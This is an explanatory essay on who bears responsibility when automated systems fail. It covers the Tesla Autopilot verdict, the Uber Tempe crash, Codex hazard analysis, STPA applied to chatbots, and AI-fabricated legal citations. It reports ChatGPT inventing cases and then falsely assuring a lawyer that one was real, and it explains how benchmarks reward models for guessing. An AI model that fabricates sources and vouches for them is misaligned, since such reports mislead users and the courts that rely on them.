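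Judge Bloom identified an exception for cases where the manufacturer is responsible for the failure to read. The manual was available on the car's touchscreen, and Mary Cummings, an autonomous systems safety expert who testified for the plaintiffs, said drivers found it hard to access. Whether that explained McGee's failure to read it was a question for the jury. After the trial, Tesla pointed out that McGee had not read the paper manuals for his other cars either, which is strong evidence that the touchscreen was not the reason.

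McGee did receive on-screen messages to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but they did not warn that he could kill someone if he failed to do so. In her order, Judge Bloom treated the messages as instructions, which do not satisfy the duty to warn of a danger.

Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn because everyone knows that distracted driving is dangerous. The judge thought the relevant danger was trusting Autopilot to avoid a collision, and the jury had to consider whether that danger was obvious. McGee accepted that he was responsible for the car, but he had still thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would help him avoid crashes.

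### What the driver's habits show

McGee had owned the car for about three months and regularly drove a 100-mile commute. The car's logs show that he used Autopilot for 84% to 91% of his driving time. Over those months, the car locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, or about once per commute. A lockout was supposed to last for the rest of the drive, but McGee found he could pull over, put the car in park and start again. On average, he had Autopilot back 2.5 minutes after a lockout. He had already triggered one lockout on the drive that ended in the crash, and was one warning away from another.

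The plaintiffs argued from these records that Tesla's penalty was too weak and that the company had the data to know it. A driver who resets the system in a few minutes has learned to defeat the lockout without learning to pay attention. Moore argued that a one-week suspension would have worked better on McGee, who strongly disliked driving without Autopilot. Either he would have watched the road to avoid a suspension, or the earlier lockout would have left him without Autopilot at the junction. Tesla introduced one-week suspensions in its 2023 recall, which made it awkward for the company to argue that they would have no effect.

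Tesla can use the same figures to show that McGee was unusually reckless and ignored repeated warnings. A driver who dismissed 23 lockouts might well have reached for his phone in any car. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that he could have done so without Autopilot and that other drivers run the same stop sign. Tesla also said that the car detected his hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, so a stricter version of that check would not have caught him. But this supports the plaintiffs' other complaint, that Tesla was checking the wrong thing. NHTSA later found the same weakness in many other Autopilot crashes.

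McGee's habits seem to count more heavily against Tesla than the crash alone would. A carmaker cannot prevent a driver from dropping a phone once, but Tesla's own system had recorded twenty-three lockouts in three months, a pattern that a longer lockout might have interrupted. It is less certain that a longer lockout would have saved Benavides, because nobody can know what McGee would have done on that road while steering for himself, though he would at least have had a strong reason not to look down for long.

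### The verdict in figures

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, and a defendant pays its own percentage of the compensation. The jurors assigned 67% to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Jalopnik reports Tesla's share for each plaintiff, which can be used to calculate the total awards.

| | Full amount | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
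| Compensation to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensation | about $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total for Tesla to pay | | about $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla did not have to pay his share of about $86 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

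Punitive damages therefore make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. In car cases, Florida reserves them for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Judge Bloom allowed the jury to consider them because Tesla had left Autopilot available on unsuitable roads after the NTSB's warning, even though the company could have restricted it. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, calling the system state of the art. Bloom replied that the Key Largo plaintiffs had more evidence of what Tesla knew and could have changed.

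The jurors may have based Tesla's 33% share of the fault on the lack of a location limit, the weak monitoring, the missing alarm, the warnings or some combination. Another manufacturer therefore cannot tell from the verdict whether it should fix a capability limit or do more to prevent misuse. Tesla has cited this uncertainty in seeking a new trial, arguing that the verdict must fall if the evidence for even one of the theories was insufficient.

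### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where it argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). By early December 2026, there were no reports of a decision.

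Tesla's supporters have focused on how the verdict could affect other companies. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce say it could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A manufacturers' association says it would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Tesla had similarly argued in its motion to the trial court that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, and that liability for those few would discourage companies from offering it.

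This argument is strongest for emergency braking. If a company were liable for crashes that its automatic braking failed to prevent, even when no rival's system could have prevented them, it might prefer not to offer the feature. The argument is weaker for the location limit and the monitoring. There, the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to restrict a convenience or supervise its use better, and liability for leaving out such safeguards gives companies a reason to add them.

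The punitive damages may be reduced even if the verdict on liability stands. Tesla argues that Florida law caps them at three times its share of the compensation, and Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also relies on a pre-trial agreement to apply that cap. The cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million and the total award to about $170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least apply the cap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026).

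### The Uber crash in Tempe and the moral crumple zone

The division of responsibility was very different after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver, was supposed to be watching the road but had been looking at a phone.

The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and reduced the crew from two to one. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging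 the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the title term for a human operator who is blamed for an accident despite having had only limited control over what a complicated system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility for an accident, which protects the technology and its maker.

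Tempe fits the idea in part. Vasquez had no control over the software or the staffing, and worked alone, mostly watching a machine work. But Vasquez could have looked up and braked, so the conviction did not simply blame someone who was powerless. Legal procedure also explains much of the contrast with Miami. A prosecutor must decide whether each party committed a crime and cannot assign a company a third of the fault. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, so no civil jury divided the fault.

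In *Benavides*, the idea of a moral crumple zone fits Tesla's defence better than it fits the verdict. Tesla asked the jury to treat McGee as the sole cause of the crash, which would have excluded its own design choices from the assessment of fault. The jurors declined, and Tesla owes far more than McGee's notional share of the compensation. OpenAI has also pointed to users' misuse in its defence against lawsuits over ChatGPT.

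McGee had considerable control over the car. He chose the road and the speed, and he could have stopped by looking up and braking. Both sides accepted that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. Tesla's opportunities came earlier, when it decided where Autopilot would work and how long a lockout would last. Elish's idea explains why a jury should consider those earlier decisions as well as the last few seconds, but people who accept it could still disagree about whether McGee deserved 50% or 90% of the blame.

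## Hazard analyses of language models: Codex and STPA

Tesla's manual named the kinds of road on which drivers should use Autosteer, so investigators and lawyers could tell when a driver had used it elsewhere. A general-purpose language model has no comparable list of intended uses. This was a problem for OpenAI when it analysed the hazards of Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code to write programs. Programmers used Codex through GitHub's Copilot assistant or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Codex is long obsolete, but the paper is still a useful worked example of a conventional hazard analysis applied to a language model.

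### Measuring capability before looking for hazards

Someone analysing the hazards of a brake already knows what brakes do and how they fail. Khlaaf and colleagues note that risk assessments tacitly depend on such knowledge, and that nobody yet fully had it for language models. They therefore measured what Codex could do before considering what harm it might cause, although they admit this order may seem counter-intuitive.

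Even measuring Codex's capability was difficult because it had no fixed specification. Engineers judge ordinary software against a written specification, but each Codex user supplied a new one as a prompt, often a few lines of English. English is ambiguous, so people can disagree about whether a program does what the user asked for. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore graded prompts by the properties that make a formal specification demanding, and tested how well Codex handled prompts with those properties.

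Codex could relate two or three variables to one another but struggled with four or more, even when the prompt was short. It produced no correct solutions to problems in which several processes run at once and have to coordinate. It did best when the answer fit in a single function or module, and it could not handle a high-level specification for an aircraft. Whether its code was correct often depended on a single word in the prompt.

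These results describe what Codex could do, but not what it should have been able to do. Its trouble with four variables is a functional insufficiency only if programmers need to rely on the model for such problems. Its inability to write aircraft software was even an advantage, because it made one of the worst hazards unlikely.

A year later, at the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that evaluating the risks of general-purpose models is "intractable" without a defined operating domain, because the models have too many possible applications. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. She proposed borrowing the operational design domain from automated driving and assessing one application at a time.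 For each application, the analyst records who uses the system and whom it affects, where in the system a hazard arises, and which protected characteristics and assets are at stake.

Her example is a program that looks for skin cancer in images. Its training data represent some groups poorly, so it is more likely to miss a cancer on darker skin. If the stated domain covers patients of every skin tone, this is an insufficiency, and the developer has to fix it or narrow the domain. Trail of Bits (2023) similarly recommended to the US government that auditors measure an AI system against verifiable claims about what it should do.

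A stated domain can also help a company avoid responsibility. The maker of a general chatbot could exclude medical questions in its terms of use and then call anyone who asks one a misuser. Khlaaf's proposal therefore works best with the ISO 21448 rule that a maker must analyse predictable use outside the stated conditions.

### The risk index

Khlaaf and colleagues adapted their scales from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E. They gave each hazard a number from 1 to 4 for severity and a letter from A to E for probability. Together these form the hazard risk index, which determines who may accept the risk.

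| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic, such as a death | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2: critical, such as consequential errors affecting many people | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3: major, such as consequential errors affecting a few people | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
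| 4: minor, such as errors with no lasting harm | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If a risk is "unacceptable", the company must stop operations and correct the problem immediately. Senior managers decide whether to accept an "undesirable" risk, and an "acceptable with review" risk needs only a management review.

Traditional severity categories cover death, injury and damage. Khlaaf and colleagues added harms that a language model's text can cause, including radicalisation, discrimination and errors of judgement with serious consequences. Their catastrophic category includes "direct harm", which they define broadly enough to cover abusive text that makes someone suffer. Read literally, the scale therefore puts a distressing insult in the same category as a death.

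The letters are also less exact than they look. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks from records of other valves, but Codex was too new to have such records. Khlaaf and colleagues based their probabilities on verbal descriptions and the results of the capability tests.

### Three hazards from the Codex table

The published table is a simplified sample of the full analysis and contains three hazards.

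| Hazard | Source | Before controls | Main controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious groups use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems | Application | 1E: acceptable with review | Limits on requests and on generating helper functions | 3E: acceptable with review |
| Codex writes code that treats some groups unfairly | Application | 2B: unacceptable | Usage policies, blocked completions, documentation, better data | 2C: undesirable |
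| Codex continues buggy code with more bugs | Alignment | 2B: unacceptable | Security analysis tools, targeted training, documentation | 2C: undesirable |

Helping to build a weapon received a severity of 1 because people could die, and a probability of E because Codex could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. The controls lowered the rating to 3E, which is in the same decision class, so they didn't change whether OpenAI could accept the risk under the index. The lower severity is also odd, because a limit on requests makes it harder to build a weapon with Codex but doesn't make a finished weapon less deadly. The probability was already at the bottom of the scale, so only the severity could be reduced.

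The other two hazards were more ordinary and received worse ratings. In one, Codex suggests code that allows only two genders, and the finished application misgenders people. In the other, a programmer improving existing software enters a prompt that contains a bug. Copilot completes it with more defects, and the resulting security holes expose the software's users.

For both hazards, the controls lowered the probability by one step, from probable to occasional. That moved the hazards from a class in which OpenAI must stop operations to one in which senior managers may accept the risk. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that how much each control lowers the index still needs further evaluation, so the decision to keep operating would depend on an unconfirmed estimate.

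### Insufficiency, overreliance and malice in one list

Khlaaf and colleagues sorted hazards by source, including applications, alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches the user's intentions), system design, legal oversight, security, and economic and environmental effects. This scheme does not separate capability limits from misuse. They listed the weapons builder under applications, beside the programmer who unknowingly accepts biased code, and the buggy completions, which are a capability limit, under alignment. They listed overreliance under system design, describing programmers who trust the model so much that they miss details they would have caught by working manually. They call this "falling asleep at the wheel", which recalls the sleeping driver in ISO 21448.

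This arrangement has the advantage of giving OpenAI something to do about every hazard, and it keeps analysts from dismissing any hazard as misuse. But it also separates causes that act together. Buggy code does harm only if Codex produces it and the programmer accepts it. The controls listed for that hazard deal with the code and the documentation. Two measures that would slow the programmer down, highlighting generated code and adding a delay between requests, appear elsewhere in the paper as remedies for overreliance, so an engineer who worked only from the table would miss them.

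Controls also need to differ by the user's intention. Documentation can help an honest programmer recognise the model's weaknesses, but it will not deter someone building a weapon. Khlaaf later made the more basic criticism that the categories in the list of sources were too general to help analysts find hazards systematically.

### What better models do to the 1E rating

The probability rating of E (improbable) for weapons and aerospace systems depended on Codex's limited capabilities, and Khlaaf and colleagues warned that the risk might increase as the model advanced. They therefore specified continuous evaluation of its capabilities as the way to verify the controls. In the risk index, a rise in probability from improbable to remote gives 1D, which senior managers would have to accept or reject. A rise to occasional gives 1C, which is unacceptable. Greater capability can worsen the rating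 this much even if malicious users are no more numerous or determined than before.

Coding models can now write far more than single functions, so the reason given for the E rating no longer applies. The right rating for a current model would also depend on its safeguards and on what else a weapons builder needs, such as materials and test sites. Developers still use capability limits as a safety argument, and they have to repeat the assessment for each new model.

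Controls also become more important as capability grows. If the limits on requests and helper functions still reduced the severity from 1 to 3, they would turn an undesirable 1D into an acceptable 3D, and an unacceptable 1C into an undesirable 3C. The decision would then depend on controls that made no difference to it in 2022, so the developer would need much better evidence that they work. The developer would also face more pressure to remove them, because honest programmers want a capable model to write helper functions.

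Progress may instead reduce the third hazard. A better model writes fewer bugs, which could move the rating from 2B towards 2D. But programmers may then check its code less, as the drivers did in the invented Level 2 example, and lose part of the improvement.

### Systems that do not work

While OpenAI was trying to foresee the effects of a capable model, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that most discussion of AI policy takes for granted that the products work. People who worry about malicious use, for example, assume that the system will do what the malicious user wants. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough applicants from each protected group, but rarely whether its predictions are valid.

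Raji and colleagues started from a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, and grouped the failures into four classes.

| Class | Kinds of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The task makes no sense, or the necessary data do not exist | Software that claims to detect criminality from a face |
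| Engineering failures | Poor design, poor implementation, missing safety features | An Idaho formula for disability benefits built on badly corrupted records |
| Failures after deployment | Changed conditions, deliberate attacks, unanticipated interactions | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with advice on what not to do |
| Communication failures | False or misleading claims about capability | Amazon's promotion of face recognition to police at a lower confidence threshold than it later said they should use |

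The class of impossible tasks covers a case that the engineering standards leave out. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer should improve an insufficient function or restrict its use, but these measures are adequate only if the function can work in some setting. No improvement will let software read criminality from a face, so the only adequate measure is not to sell such software.

Raji and colleagues also count some misuse as a failure of the system. Records showed that police in Las Vegas had used unsuitable images in almost half of their face recognition searches in one year, which greatly increased the chance of false matches. Raji and colleagues call this an unanticipated interaction, though a safety engineer would call it foreseeable misuse. They argue that designers can pre-empt misuse with instructions, warnings or error conditions, and that if designers do not, the system "does not function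 properly". ISO treats indirect misuse similarly in ISO 21448. Under ISO's ranking of protective measures, software that rejects a blurred image is better than a warning.

Calling a problem a failure of function also has legal advantages. Regulators have to weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, which is easier when the product does not work and so has few benefits. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the company intended to deceive. In 2022, Raji and colleagues knew of no product liability verdict based on defective software, but they expected fewer obstacles where the software was part of a physical product. The 2025 Key Largo verdict against Tesla fits that expectation.

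The 283 cases cannot show what share of AI harm comes from systems that do not work, because Raji and colleagues selected cases in which the system did not work. The cases also predate the spread of chatbots. Raji and colleagues complained that fears of misuse exaggerated what language models could do. Their complaint was reasonable for the models of 2022, but it has weakened as models have improved. Their classes of failure have held up better. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* reproduced them for general-purpose AI and added that some failures appear only in realistic use, so a good test result is not enough to show that a system works.

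It is also harder to judge whether a chatbot works than whether a formula that calculates benefits does, because the same model may write a good letter and give dangerous advice about medicines. Nobody can say that it doesn't work without first saying which task it was for, so the missing specification is a problem here too.

### How System-Theoretic Process Analysis works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) avoids part of this difficulty by starting from the losses people want to prevent. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as a control problem and argue that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when every component meets its requirements. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, uses the example of a spacecraft landing on Mars. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered a touchdown, and the software switched off the engines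 while the craft was still in the air. No part had broken, but the software was using false information about the spacecraft's position.

The method has four steps. To see how it applies to a language model, suppose someone whose toilet bowl already contains bleach asks a general-purpose chatbot how to remove limescale from it. Many limescale removers are acidic, and acids release toxic chlorine gas when mixed with bleach.

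Stakeholders first decide which losses they want to prevent, which here include injury or death and damage to the company's reputation. The analyst then defines the hazard as a condition of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. A suitable hazard is that a person follows the chatbot's advice and combines chemicals that release toxic gas, with the worst surroundings being a place such as a small bathroom with no window.

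Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe hazards without distinguishing technical failures from design errors or human actions, so analysts using STPA do not separate capability limits from misuse at this stage. "The user is careless" and "the model is wrong" would be causes, not hazards. Intention makes no difference here either, and a presentation from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, explicitly includes intentional losses in its definition of safety.

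Next, the analyst reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint: people who use the chatbot's advice must not combine chemicals that release toxic gas. Another constraint is that if they do combine them, they must quickly find out how to get to safety.

In the second step, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. The company controls the chatbot through training, instructions and filters, and receives test results and complaints. The chatbot influences the user through its answers, questions and refusals, and receives only what the user types. The user controls the chemicals, and receives feedback by sight and smell. All three controllers can act on wrong or incomplete information. The chatbot may have no information about the bleach, and the user may not know that bleach reacts with acid.

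The order of the controllers is debatable, since the user also gives the chatbot instructions. But even a rough diagram shows where feedback is missing. The chatbot gets no information about what happened in the bathroom unless the user reports it, and the company may hear about an accident only if somebody complains.

In the third step, the analyst considers how each controller's actions could lead to the hazard. There are four possibilities:

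- An action is dangerous in the circumstances: the chatbot recommends an acidic product while there is bleach in the bowl.
- A necessary action is missing: the chatbot gives no warning about mixing products.
- An action comes at the wrong time: the company corrects a known error weeks after the first reports.
- An action lasts too long or ends too soon: the user stops rinsing before the bleach has gone.

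STPA calls these unsafe control actions. The company, the chatbot and the user all appear in the same list.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists software, human error, design errors, flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems among the causes. The table gives some scenarios in which the chatbot recommends an acidic product while there is bleach in the bowl. The middle column, which STPA does not require, uses the terms of the engineering standards.

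| Scenario | Kind of cause | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A bug deletes the message in which the user mentioned bleach | Fault | Check that the model receives the whole conversation |
| The model has the message but gets the chemistry wrong | Capability limit | Test the model on common household products |
| The user does not mention bleach, and the chatbot does not ask | Capability limit and use error | Ask what is already in the bowl |
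| The user skips the question to get a faster answer | Foreseeable misuse | Withhold the recommendation until the user answers |
| Someone who wants to hurt a housemate pretends to be cleaning | Deliberate abuse | Look for signs of intent, and limit help with producing gas |

The third scenario resembles the experiment in which people left symptoms out of their messages to a medical chatbot. An STPA analyst would look for such omissions and treat them as missing feedback between two controllers.

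The distinction between honest and malicious users matters again when someone chooses safety measures, because a warning about acid and bleach also tells an attacker what to mix. This warning is easy to justify, since manufacturers print it on the bottles. For a less familiar reaction, the company would have to weigh the number of people a warning might save against the help it might give an attacker.

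### Applying STPA to real AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three uses of AI: a Dutch system that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection; a Canadian project to adjust insulin doses automatically for people with diabetes; and the use of image generators by artists who plan videos. The researchers drew three control structures for each case, covering different parts of development and use.

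They found that the four steps needed only modest changes. The largest change concerned losses, because AI can cause harms that traditional safety analysis seldom considers, such as a loss of privacy or creative diversity. They also found that drawing a boundary around the model was of limited use, because developers choose the training data and architecture but do not directly control what the model learns.

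Rismani and colleagues sorted the unsafe control actions into three groups. The most common were functional, such as an insulin pump that fails to release enough insulin or a false sepsis alarm. Others came from poor design decisions or misuse, and the rest from poor communication or coordination. The second group therefore includes both a developer who sets a safety filter badly and a user who misuses the product. This grouping makes sense for finding bad decisions wherever people make them, but it is less helpful to a court that has to decide between the developer and the user.

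Some causes originated with neither the model nor the user. In the image generator case, the team that built the model often used data that another team had collected earlier, with no feedback between them. A safety analyst might have too little time to review the data before launch. Both problems could lead to a harmful image, but they would be hard to record as either a capability limit or misuse.

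The study is good evidence that engineers can apply STPA to AI, but not that STPA makes AI safer. The lead author carried out the analyses, and other people checked them. Nobody compared the results with those of another method or measured whether harm fell. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, but they developed the method, and most of its uses have been outside AI. Rismani and colleagues add that STPA takes expertise and time, and that the results depend on the analyst's values.

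*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that helps engineers with safety analysis. It treats the tool's language model, its automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis covers carelessness, design flaws and sabotage together, and its hazards include an unrecorded request to the model, a report that goes out despite unresolved errors, and a description that someone has tampered with to influence the result.

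### Who has the duty to act

One objection to STPA is that somebody still has to assign duties. If the company, the chatbot and the user all contribute to the hazard, each person involved can blame another controller.

Leveson and Thomas partly answer this by having engineers assign responsibilities to each controller once analysts have identified them all. Together, these responsibilities must satisfy the safety constraints. In their aircraft example, an electronic unit pulses the brakes during a skid. The crew decide when to brake, and they take over if the unit malfunctions. Rismani and colleagues similarly see STPA as a way to trace a harm back to the people who could have prevented it.

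This works well in aviation because airlines select, train and supervise their crews. A chatbot company cannot do the same with the public. Its terms of use can require customers to mention every chemical in the room, but few will read them. Leveson and Thomas warn that a control structure does not imply that users will obey, so the analyst must still consider what happens when they don't do what the company expects. For design purposes, the company therefore keeps its own duties even when it assigns one to the user.

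The ability to control something is also a poor guide to blame. The person holding the bottle has the last chance to prevent the accident, as the doctor does in the sepsis case. If responsibility always fell on whoever had the last chance, STPA would produce the moral crumple zones that Elish describes.

A fairer rule would give each duty to the party with both the information and the means to act on it. Only the company can make the chatbot ask what is in the bowl, so under that rule it should build in the question. The user is the only one who knows the answer and should give it honestly. Someone who lies to obtain toxic gas is to blame for the harm, but the company must still consider such people when designing the chatbot.

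That rule is a judgement about fairness, which an analyst has to add to STPA. The method also doesn't determine how much a company should spend on a safeguard, or whether its share of the fault is 10% or 33%. A jury could use the analysis as a list of what each party might have done differently, but would still have to distinguish an honest mistake from recklessness or malice.

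## Fabricated legal citations: responsibility placed on the user

A lawyer who signs a court filing has the last chance to catch a mistake in it, and courts have held lawyers responsible for mistakes that came from a chatbot. In the best-known kind, a language model invents a court decision, often with plausible judges and page numbers, and someone files it without checking that it exists. The invention, which researchers call a hallucination, is a capability limit, and filing it unchecked is misuse that any developer can now foresee.

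### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely publicised case of AI-fabricated legal citations arose from Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca, which alleged that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz wanted decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he assumed was a kind of "super search engine".

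Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue his side, then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, which ChatGPT made up. In one invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a claim over a passenger's death turns into one over an overbooked flight, and the docket number belongs to a different case. Schwartz could not find the full decision but still relied on it in court. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases.

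Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the decisions. When the judge ordered copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted text that ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two major legal databases.

In June 2023, Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the problem promptly. The penalty was therefore partly for misleading the court, conduct that had little to do with ChatGPT's design.

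### The cases since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database held 99 cases in May 2025 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

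In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them, or 59%, and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, most of which were inventions. About 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases, and 20% were false quotations.

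Penalties vary widely. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 in May 2026 and sent him on a three-hour course. The lawyer had learned that his draft contained invented quotations, asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reviewing it. The largest American sum Vaquill found in a case involving a lawyer was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where someone had deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law they were supposed to support. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights excluded a Romanian lawyer for two years over invented cases and other errors.

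### Why courts hold the filer responsible

American courts rely mainly on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law or deserve serious consideration. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar duty. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that the court expected a reasonably competent lawyer to check every reference independently. These duties concern what the lawyer files, so they apply whether an error came from a chatbot, a trainee or the lawyer's own memory.

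Citations are also easy to check. The European judges thought that a "cursory" search of their database would have exposed many of the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) recounts how a New York judge fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*. The judge rejected her claim that she had checked the citations by hand, because doing so would have exposed the fakes instantly. Few other uses of chatbots allow such a simple test. For example, a patient who asks about a headache cannot look up the right answer in an index.

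The developer is also absent from these cases. *Mata* was a dispute between a passenger and an airline, and the judge could discipline the lawyers who appeared, but OpenAI was not a party. Courts often do not know which developer's product caused the problem. In Vaquill's count, the database did not identify the tool in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The judges who imposed sanctions found that the filer had failed in a duty, but unlike the Miami jury in the Tesla case, they did not have to decide whether the developer had failed too.

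These reasons apply less well to people without lawyers. Rule 11 covers them, but they have no professional training and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Hiltzik found in 2025 that judges seldom fined them but might dismiss their claims. Under safety standards, a maker should plan for mistakes like theirs. The argument for a duty on the developer is therefore strongest for these filers, who account for most of the American entries.

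### Why models guess

ISO's order of protective measures puts warnings last, so a developer following it would first try to make the model invent fewer cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that developers could do more to prevent this, because the way they train and test models rewards guessing.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns patterns from a large body of text. These patterns help with spelling but not with arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Legal citations are similarly arbitrary, since the parties' names do not indicate the volume or page. *PhantomBench* (2026) also describes fabrication as most common for rare facts, and names law as a field where this is a particular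 concern.

A model could still avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but the second part of the explanation is that most tests discourage this answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave only partial credit. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns none.

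They propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then scores an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The model that is 30% sure would now score an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points by guessing, so it should abstain.

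OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |

The model that abstained more often than o4-mini gave two-thirds fewer wrong answers, and its share of right answers was only two percentage points lower. A ranking by right answers alone would still put o4-mini first.

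Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the paper assigns much of the responsibility to benchmarks used across the field. But a developer decides how much weight to give those benchmarks and how to use ratings from people. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people often prefer confident answers, and holds that some hallucination is unavoidable and that such incentives add to it.

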